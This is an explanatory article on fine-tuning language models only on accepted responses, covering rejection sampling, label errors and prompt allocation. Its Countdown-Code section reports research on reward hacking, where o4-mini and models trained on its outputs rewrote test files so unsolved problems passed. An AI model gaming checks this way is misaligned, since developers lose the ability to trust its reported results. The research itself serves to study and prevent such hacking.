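# Fine-tuning language models on desirable examples only, over repeated rounds

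## What fine-tuning on desirable examples only means

Positive-only fine-tuning trains a language model only on responses labeled "desirable". Usually, the model answers a set of prompts, a person or program labels the answers, the developer discards those that fail, and the model trains on the rest as ordinary worked examples. The updated model then answers prompts again, and the process repeats. Failed answers do not directly affect training, whereas preference training and most reinforcement learning use them to make similar text less likely. The best-known version is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which developers now use mainly for mathematics, programming and software agents.

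### One cycle

Suppose a developer has the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?" and its answer, 8, on file. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and sampling draws from that distribution, so the replies can differ. Of eight sampled replies, three might end in 8, four might end in 24 (twelve times two), and one might break off before reaching an answer. A verifier is a program that checks responses. Here it compares each reply's final number with the one on file and passes the three that end in 8.

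Those three are the accepted responses, and the model's pass rate on the prompt is 3/8. The developer pairs each accepted response with the prompt, adds the three pairs to the training set, and discards the other five responses. After doing the same for a few thousand more prompts, the developer trains the model on the set, which completes one round. If all eight samples had failed, the prompt would have added no examples to the training set.

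*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports figures for a real cycle of this kind. The model had to rank a list of items to recommend, and a response passed if it had the right format and put the known correct item first. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts and kept at most one passing response per prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that left 1,912 training examples out of 48,000 responses, and about two thirds of the prompts yielded none.

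Discarding undesirable examples matters a good deal. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a large model for coding and agent work, on filtered and unfiltered trajectories (records of an agent's successive actions). Before this fine-tuning, the model averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks. Training on unfiltered trajectories lowered the average to 0.205, while training on filtered ones raised it to 0.421. The filter mostly prevented damage, since the gain over the starting model was only 0.016.

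A filter can keep bad examples if its check misses their flaws. For instance, a response can reach the correct answer through wrong working. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trained groups of cooperating models with a loop of this kind, had to change the selection step to avoid fine-tuning on lucky guesses.

### The terms and the arithmetic

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

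$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If a four-token response has token probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, its probability is their product, 0.252.

The negative log-likelihood of a response is minus the logarithm of that probability, in this case 1.378. Supervised fine-tuning means adjusting $\theta$ to make this number small on a set of example responses. In positive-only training the examples are the accepted set $\mathcal{A}$:

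$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If training moves the four token probabilities to 0.95, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the response's probability rises to 0.479 and its loss falls to 0.736. The sum includes only tokens that the model wrote. *WHALE* (2026), which trains agents this way, excludes user prompts and tool-call results because the model should not learn to write them.

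Entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two responses has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and one that splits it 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.325 nats. When entropy is low, repeated samples are nearly identical.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For independent samples with pass rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. At a pass rate of 3/8, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@4 is 0.847 and pass@8 is 0.977. Pass@1 and pass@8 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time before training, and afterwards solves one every time and the other a tenth of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while average pass@8 falls from 0.996 to 0.785.

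The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is not symmetric. Take two possible responses, with $P=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $Q=(0.9,\,0.1)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.294+0.805=0.511$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368$$

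Let $P$ be the target, the distribution that training should approach, and $Q$ the policy. The forward KL, which averages over the target, is 0.511, and the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own samples, is 0.368. The forward KL is larger because $Q$ gives the second response a fifth of the probability that $P$ gives it, and that shortfall has weight 0.5 in the forward sum but only 0.1 in the reverse sum. If the policy drops the second response altogether and becomes (1, 0), the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is only 0.693. Training on accepted samples lowers a forward KL, with the accepted responses as the target. Penalties that keep a policy close to an earlier model, called the reference model, usually use the reverse KL. The term "reference model" is also used for the frozen model that supplies a round's samples.

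### What the neighbouring methods need

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, of which a judge has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

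where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to it. The quantity $h(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value under the reference model. At the start, with the policy equal to the reference model, $h$ is zero for both responses and every pair has a loss of 0.693. The loss falls as the better response gains on the worse one. So DPO requires a rejected response beside each accepted one, for the same prompt, along with the reference model's probabilities for both. The eight answers to the pen problem would supply up to fifteen pairs. A single answer that a user liked supplies none.

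Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning method that many developers of reasoning models use. It samples a group of $n$ responses to a prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and weights each response's update by its advantage, which Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

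With reward 1 for the three correct answers to the pen problem and 0 for the other five, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, whereas positive-only training on the same eight samples would use weights of 1 and 0. GRPO therefore has to keep the text and rewards of the failures. It gets a signal only from groups that mix successes with failures, because when every response in a group earns the same reward, none differs from the mean.

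### Where the method came from

Before the loop was applied to language models, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it to play the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. A neural network guided a slow tree search that picked strong moves, the network was trained to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guided a better search. The resulting player beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program. With language models, sampling and a filter replaced the tree search.

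In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning for each question, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

Several variants followed in 2023. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues) scored responses with a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, and kept the best of each batch. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues) introduced the name RFT for a single large round on school mathematics. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues) alternated between sampling a dataset and training on its higher-scoring part. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes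 and colleagues) simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail reward and called the result ReST-EM.

| Method | Samples per prompt | What it keeps | Where a round's training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | One search per board position | The moves the search favours | A fresh network |
| STaR | One, plus a retry with a hint after a failure | Reasoning with the right final answer | The original model |
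| RAFT | Several | The highest-scoring response | The current model |
| RFT | 100 | Correct responses with different equations | The pretrained model; one round only |
| ReST | Many | Responses above a rising score threshold, plus human-written ones | The previous round's model |
| ReST-EM | Many | Every response that passes | The base model |

Researchers use these names loosely. Xiong and colleagues treat RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one algorithm. The useful distinction is that RAFT repeats the process with the current model.

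The choice of starting model, shown in the last column of the table, affects how changes carry over between rounds. When each round restarts from the original model, progress from earlier rounds survives only in the data. The round-five model, for example, is the original model fine-tuned once, on samples from the round-four model. When training continues from the current model, changes to the weights accumulate, including any that damage other abilities. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two choices and found similar scores on the task itself but much better transfer to other tasks after a restart. However, restarting requires a full fine-tune every round, which is hard to do when rounds are short. *WHALE* describes an online version that sends the updated weights back to the sampling machines after each group of prompts, where continuing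 is the only sensible option.

The number of samples per problem determines which problems enter the training set. STaR used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so it gives only one answer per problem. On the pen problem, that answer would quite likely be 24, the most common result. Because 24 is wrong, the problem would be left out even though the model solves it three times in eight.

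Extra samples bring diminishing returns. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 samples per question from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. On average, 53.3 were correct, but only 5.25 of those had different equations. Adding these to the human-written solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct samples per question, but only 2.78 with different equations, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The researchers attribute this to the lack of variety. Their finding that pooling samples from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3% is consistent with that explanation.

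### Use in released models

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, one of its GPT-3.5 models, with a procedure it called FeedME. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays OpenAI's description of this procedure as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same description in less detail. The training excluded all lower-rated samples, whether they were rated 6 or 1. For the next model, text-davinci-003, OpenAI switched to reinforcement learning against a reward model.

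In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early helpful-and-harmless assistant and Llama 2 Chat among the systems whose developers used rejection sampling. The method is poorly documented, however. Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* notes that there is no canonical implementation and that developers apply the method at different points, either after instruction tuning or after reinforcement learning.

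The second placement became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, credits DeepSeek's work for its own version, which sits between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four reasoning attempts per query, and filters, including a check of the final answer, reduce these to about a million examples. The developers then train a clean pretrained checkpoint on these examples and start the second stage from the resulting model. They explain that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but takes a lot of resources to spread that improvement over a large range of queries.

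*GLM-5* (2026) reports the same two stages. Its developers used rejection sampling to build fine-tuning data for logical reasoning, and combined it with expert reinforcement learning to improve the data for coding and agent tasks. They then applied reinforcement learning based on GRPO, with groups of 32 responses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports fine-tuning followed by GRPO, but for separate specialist models. The developers then transferred the specialists' skills to the final model by distillation, training it to match them. In these pipelines, fine-tuning on selected responses prepares a model for reinforcement learning and does not replace it.

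Work on agents has started to select individual steps instead of whole runs. A software agent may take dozens of steps, most of them sound, and still fail its tests. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes RFT as a standard method for agents but criticizes it for discarding such runs entirely. It uses a second model to judge each step, then keeps the bad steps in the context but excludes them from the loss. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, plain RFT improved the resolution rate by 2.4% and the step-level version improved it by 3.7%. *GLM-5* masks erroneous segments in the same way. This is still positive-only training, but the label applies to a step instead of a whole response.

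### When it is a natural choice

The simplest case is a developer who has ratings of single answers but no pairs of answers to compare. Users of a deployed assistant mostly see one answer to each question, so a thumbs-up doesn't show how a second answer would have compared. Positive-only training can use this data directly, while DPO needs someone to produce and judge a second answer first.

Another good reason to use this method is that outputs are easy to check, as when a program can compare a number or run a test suite. The loop then needs only the ability to sample from the model and score the samples, as Singh and colleagues put it. The method is also simple to implement, since any team that can fine-tune a model on a file of examples can run a round. Sampling, scoring and training can run one after another, so Dong and colleagues had to load only one model at a time, whereas proximal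 policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at that time, typically kept four in memory.

Failed responses are sometimes unusable or mislabelled. A developer may have to delete them because they contain personal data or dangerous instructions. The "failed" label may also be unreliable, because a correct program can time out and a satisfied user may give no rating. A bad response that was accepted does harm under any method, but a good response labelled "failed" does active harm only if the loss makes failed responses less likely. Positive-only training only loses one example. Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar for mathematics, where a wrong final answer is a coarse reason to penalise every line of working before it.

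None of this helps if the model almost never succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stopped solving new problems because it got no training signal from the unsolved ones, so they added hints containing the correct answer. The other common remedy is to train on a stronger model's successes. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks, kept 40,820 successful trajectories, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them.

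## Choosing prompts and deciding which responses are desirable

Positive-only training raises the probability of every accepted response, including those labeled desirable by mistake. Prompts that the model already solves reliably can also fill the training set with examples from which it learns little.

### Where labels come from

Labels come from paid raters, users, verifiers, reward models and model judges (language models prompted to evaluate responses). Paid raters can assess almost anything, including tone and usefulness, but they are slow and expensive. User approval is free but only shows that someone liked an answer.

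Verifiers take little compute and are consistent, and their typical mistake depends on what they check. A program that compares final answers with a reference mostly errs by rejecting correct ones, for instance when the response has "1/2" and the reference has "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checking errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7–14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they rejected 42–65% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) reduces these wrong rejections by having a small language model re-examine the rejected answers.

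Test suites for programs tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few tests can't cover every input. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejects, although about half of those programs are correct.

Reward models can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, which Gupta and Joshi list, accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Model judges can assess open-ended writing, but they tend to accept too much. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some judges even accept responses with no content. Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time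 on average. Polling several judges helps less when they make similar mistakes, and nine leading models overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes.

Agreement between samples is another signal of quality. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours queries whose retained attempts reach the same answer, because a lucky guess is less likely to recur. But a model can also repeat a mistake. In one set of results that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of the harder AIME 2024 problems.

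### Turning scores into labels

Raters, reward models and many judges produce scores, so the developer needs a rule for converting them into labels. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.825. Four responses to a harder prompt score 0.40, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.00, with a mean of 0.15.

| Rule | Kept on the easier prompt | Kept on the harder prompt |
|---|---|---|
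| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | All four | None |
| At or above the prompt's mean | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Top half | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.12 |
| Best of four | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The fixed threshold applies one standard to every prompt and can leave a hard prompt with no examples. The other rules compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so they always label at least one desirable. On the harder prompt, they all select the response that scored 0.40, and the top-half rule also selects one that scored 0.12. The loss treats these responses the same as the one that scored 0.95, although they are only the best of a poor group.

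Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, write the per-prompt rule as $f(x,y)\ge b(x)$, where $f(x,y)$ is the response's score and $b(x)$ is a baseline for the prompt, typically its average reward. In their language-model experiment, they applied the top-half rule by sampling four responses per prompt from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and marking the two with the highest reward-model scores as preferred. Training on the preferred responses alone raised the average reward.

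Keeping the best of $N$ responses can work because the kept responses beat the model's own average. Imitating the best of four on the harder prompt would move the model's average score from 0.15 towards 0.40. This helps when quality comes in degrees, as with helpfulness or style, but is much less useful for safety or for correctness, where the best of several wrong answers is still wrong. A developer can combine the rules by taking the best of $N$ and discarding it if it falls below a fixed floor. The floor is essential with pass-or-fail rewards because if all $N$ responses fail, they tie for the highest score, and a rule that keeps the maximum would accept them all.

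### How label errors affect the training set

Let $s$ be the success rate, the share of a model's responses that really are good. With a perfect label this equals the pass rate. Let $a$ be the share of good responses that the label accepts and $b$ the share of bad ones that it accepts. The share of the kept set that is good is then

$$\frac{a\,s}{a\,s+b\,(1-s)}$$

If a label accepts 95% of good responses and 5% of bad ones, the share of good responses in the kept set depends on how many were good to begin with. When 500 of 1,000 responses are good, the label accepts 475 good and 25 bad, so 95% of the kept set is good. When only 100 are good, it accepts 95 good and 45 bad, and the good share falls to 68%. The table also includes the judge and the rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi describe on MATH-500.

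| Label | Good share at 50% success | At 10% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of good, 5% of bad | 95% | 68% | 28% |
| Model judge (83.8% of good, 33.6% of bad) | 71% | 22% | 5% |
| Rule-based checker (89.6% of good, 0% of bad) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In positive-only training, accepting a bad response is usually worse than rejecting a good one. If 10% of responses are good, raising $a$, the fraction of good responses accepted, from 95% to 100% increases the good share of the training data only from 68% to 69%. Halving $b$, the fraction of bad responses accepted, from 5% to 2.5% increases it to 81%. A strict checker that rejects many correct answers can therefore be a better filter than a judge with more balanced error rates, provided that enough responses pass.

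The error rates also change with the prompt and the model that answers it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without seeing the reference answers. Judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty. They caught fewer wrong answers from stronger models, whose mistakes were harder to spot. According to figures quoted by Gupta and Joshi, judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, and the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generating model improved.

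On problems that the model solves 10% of the time, the share of kept responses that are good drops from 68% to 53% if the labeling method accepts only 51% of good responses and still accepts 5% of bad ones. A judge tested on responses from the first round's model may also do worse on those from a later, stronger model. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers where they could. This allows a fair comparison of judges but doesn't show what share of the kept responses would be correct on a prompt that the model rarely solves.

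Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful than random ones, at least in reinforcement learning, where researchers have tested this most. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems while randomly flipping correct and incorrect verdicts at set rates. With no verdicts flipped, the model solved 20.8% of problems at the first attempt. When the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance summed to 0.7, it solved 16.0% if most errors were rejections and 14.6% if most were acceptances. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model could learn to write "python" every time because the error was consistent, which random errors are not.

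### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a small number of wrongly accepted responses. The model played an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It saw two files, one with a blank for the expression and one with the test that checked it, and could change both. It could therefore pass by solving the problem, altering the problem, or rewriting the test to always succeed. The researchers counted passing without solving the original problem as a hack, and they could detect every hack by evaluating the expression against the original numbers.

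The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks. No one had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the kept solutions, then trained them further with GRPO, using the test result as the main reward.

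Without the fine-tuning stage, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers used the other six to test the effect of fine-tuning first. All six had hacking rates near zero straight after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. So 1.2% contamination was enough to make some models learn to hack, but not others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also seems to have learned a particular technique from the contamination. In nearly all its hacks, it rewrote the test file, as o4-mini had done, whereas a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

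The researchers also varied the contamination rate while keeping the training set at 2,000 examples. In all three small models, hacking began later at 5% contamination than at 10% or 20%. In two of them, it also levelled off lower, at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45–52% at the higher rates. The third model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80% at every rate.

When the hacks were removed before fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no hacking, and the rate of real solutions reached about 78%, higher than with any other remedy tested. Removing them required an exact check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed set of examples.

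The damage appeared only during reinforcement learning, while the flawed test was still rewarding hacks, so the experiment is indirect evidence about positive-only training. But further rounds of rejection sampling with the same test would also accept every hack, and the same remedy would apply, which is to audit the accepted set with a stricter check than the one that selected it. Contaminated demonstrations do not always lead to widespread hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the test result alone again led to hacking, but a method that added a learned reward based on the demonstrations kept hacking minimal, presumably because the other 90% contained no hacks.

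### Grading prompts by pass rate

Developers usually grade a prompt's difficulty by the model's own pass rate on it, but there are no standard cut-offs. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls a problem hard at a pass rate of 0.3 or less and easy at 0.8 or more. These grades are rough when the sample is small. In eight samples, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 yields no successes 17% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 0.02 yields none 85% of the time.

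Easy prompts dominate the training set if a developer draws the same number of samples for every prompt, say 100 for each of 100 prompts, and keeps every accepted response.

| Prompts | Pass rate | Expected number kept | Share | Kept with a cap of four per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 0.8 | 4,000 | 86% | 200 | 56% |
| 30 middling | 0.2 | 600 | 13% | 120 | 33% |
| 20 hard | 0.02 | 40 | 0.9% | about 40 | 11% |

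Hard prompts make up a fifth of the prompts but supply under 1% of the 4,640 kept responses. Keeping at most four responses per prompt raises that share to 11% by discarding most of the responses to easy prompts, but it doesn't add any responses to hard ones. A hard prompt yields only two successes on average, and about 13% of hard prompts yield none.

With a quota, we sample each prompt until it has four accepted responses. This takes an average of five samples for an easy prompt, 20 for a medium one and 200 for a hard one. The total is 4,850 samples, less than half the original 10,000, and each group's share of the training set matches its share of the prompts. The total depends heavily on the hardest prompts. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would need 4,000 samples on average.

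In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on school and competition mathematics. They first examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set built by rejection sampling, and found that it had no new responses for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source. They then used a 7-billion-parameter model to build two sets of about 590,000 examples each. One aimed for 40 correct responses per problem. In the other, the number of correct responses was proportional to the problem's fail rate, up to 192, with at least one for every problem. A third set of the same size used equal sampling.

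Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% over six benchmarks after training on the equal-sampling set, 38.7% with the fixed quota and 39.7% with the proportional quota. The gains were much smaller for models that started out stronger. With the proportional quota, Llama3-70B went from 48.5% to 49.3% and DeepSeekMath-7B from 48.3% to 49.4%. Tong and colleagues suggest that DeepSeekMath had already learned most of what it could from these problems, in which case new problems would help more than new answers to old ones.

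Easy prompts still need some coverage. In small training sets, guaranteeing one sampled response per problem raised accuracy on school word problems by about eight points. Adding one response for each hard problem to the equal-sampling set barely improved accuracy on competition problems, so hard problems seem to need several examples each. To fill the quotas, Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took about 160 GPU-days, although they suggest that accepting slightly lower coverage would have required much less compute.

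Shifting the mix towards hard prompts makes label errors matter more. Suppose the label in the 100-prompt example accepts 95% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. With equal sampling and no cap, about 6% of the kept set is bad. With four accepted responses per prompt, about 20% is bad, because most accepted responses to the hardest prompts are bad. A developer who uses quotas therefore needs a label that accepts very few bad responses.

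### Prompts with no accepted response

Most pipelines drop a prompt when every sample fails. This is a reasonable default because the prompt may be faulty. Reference answers are sometimes wrong or incomplete, which causes correct responses to fail. Inspecting some of these prompts by hand is worthwhile before using more compute on them.

Another option is to sample the failed prompts again in larger batches. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example schedule of two samples per prompt, then ten, then 100, with later batches only for prompts still unsolved. On the 100-prompt example, this would take about 2,400 samples and produce at least one success for 90% of the hard prompts. *DAST* (2025) instead grades the prompts first and multiplies the number of samples for those graded middling, hard or unsolved. Either method needs a limit, because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would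 still have no successes in 112 samples about nine times in ten.

If more sampling doesn't help, the developer can show the model the correct answer as a hint, as Zelikman and colleagues did, or use a response from a stronger model. However, in preliminary experiments for *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that models given the answer often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the correct answer anyway. Such responses pass a check that looks only at the final answer. The developer can also set the prompt aside and try it again in a later round, when the model may have improved.

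### How GVM-RAFT allocates samples

Quotas set how many responses to keep. Yao and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of samples so that each training step is as accurate as possible. Their method, GVM-RAFT, adds gradient variance minimisation to RAFT. The gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the model, and its estimate is noisy because it is based on a limited number of accepted responses.

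A prompt with pass rate $p_i$ and $n_i$ samples yields about $p_i n_i$ accepted responses. Yao and colleagues show that its contribution to the variance is at most $G_i^2/(p_i n_i)$, where $G_i$ measures how large the gradients of its accepted responses are. They minimise the sum of these terms for a fixed total $N$. At the minimum, one extra sample must reduce the sum by the same amount on every prompt, so $G_i^2/(p_i n_i^2)$ is equal across prompts. Solving for $n_i$ gives

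$$n_i\propto\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

With equal gradients, a prompt at 0.02 would get 6.3 times as many samples as one at 0.8. However, this formula also spends heavily on prompts that are almost impossible or have a wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that reduces the allocation as the pass rate approaches zero:

$$n_i\propto\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i+\alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

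They set $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=2$. With equal gradients, the allocation then peaks at a pass rate of about 0.03. In the 100-prompt example with the same 10,000 samples, the formula gives each easy prompt about 57 samples, each middling one 112 and each hard one 191.

Easy prompts would still supply about three quarters of the accepted responses. This matters less than in ordinary fine-tuning because the algorithm averages the gradient within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so a prompt with 45 accepted responses counts no more than one with four. The extra samples make the hard prompts' averages less noisy.

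The developer doesn't know $p_i$ or $G_i$ in advance, so GVM-RAFT first draws a pilot batch for every prompt to estimate them, then allocates the main budget. It repeats this about every ten training steps as the model changes.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen mathematics models, using RAFT++, a version of RAFT that limits how much each update can change the model. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

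| Model | Before training | RAFT++ | With GVM | GRPO | With GVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.9% | 36.4% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

The smaller model gained 3.2 points over plain RAFT++, but the larger one gained almost nothing. Yao and colleagues also report that training converged two to four times faster, measured in update steps. That measure excludes the pilot samples, which were as numerous as the main ones in these runs, so total computation fell by less.

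### Positive-unlabelled learning

Sometimes the data contain approvals but no reliable rejections. Users may approve some answers and say nothing about the rest, which include both good and bad responses. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, which Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, define as classification from labelled positives and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains that treating all the unlabelled examples as negative biases the classifier because it penalises the good ones.

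If the approved responses are a random subset of all the good ones, a developer can correct for the good responses that users didn't approve. Suppose users approve 30% of good answers and no bad ones. If they approve 24% of answers of a certain type, then 0.24/0.30, or 80%, of answers of that type are good. Treating unapproved answers as bad would give 24%. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) attributes a method based on this random-subset assumption to Elkan and Noto, and extends it by relabelling unlabelled examples as positive when the classifier is highly confident. A developer could add to a set of approved responses in the same way. The assumption often fails with real users, who may be more likely to approve a witty answer than an equally good dull one.

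A more general correction rewrites the classifier's loss. Let $\pi$ be the share of all responses that are good, and $\ell_-$ the loss from classifying a response as bad. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) derives the identity

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_-]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_-]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell_-]$$

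The right-hand side can be computed without examples labelled bad. If 40% of responses are good, and $\ell_-$ averages 0.9 over all responses and 1.5 over the good ones, the bad responses contribute $0.9-0.4\times1.5=0.3$. With few examples the estimate can come out negative, which a true loss cannot be, so a common version replaces negative estimates with zero. The developer has to know or estimate $\pi$.

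Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, apply the idea to organisations that run a small model locally and can't afford to have a larger one grade every response. For each prompt, a large teacher model writes one answer, which serves as the positive. The small student model then samples several answers of its own, which stay unlabelled because some may be as good as the teacher's. The student scores each of them with the teacher's answer in view, and also scores the teacher's answer itself. If $r_k$ is the score of candidate $k$ minus the teacher's score, the candidate's weight is

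$$w_k\propto\sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{r_k/\tau}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control how sharply the weights favour high scores. The weights for each prompt add up to one, and training moves the student's relative probabilities for the candidates towards them. With $\gamma=1$ and $\tau=1.2$, candidates at 0, −1 and −3 get weights of 0.81, 0.19 and 0.01.

This avoids a hard division into good and bad, but like other per-prompt rules, it favors the best candidate even when all of them are poor. If the three candidates score −3, −4 and −6, all far below the teacher's answer, the best still gets a weight of 0.86. The method is also not strictly positive-only, since raising one candidate's relative probability lowers the others'.

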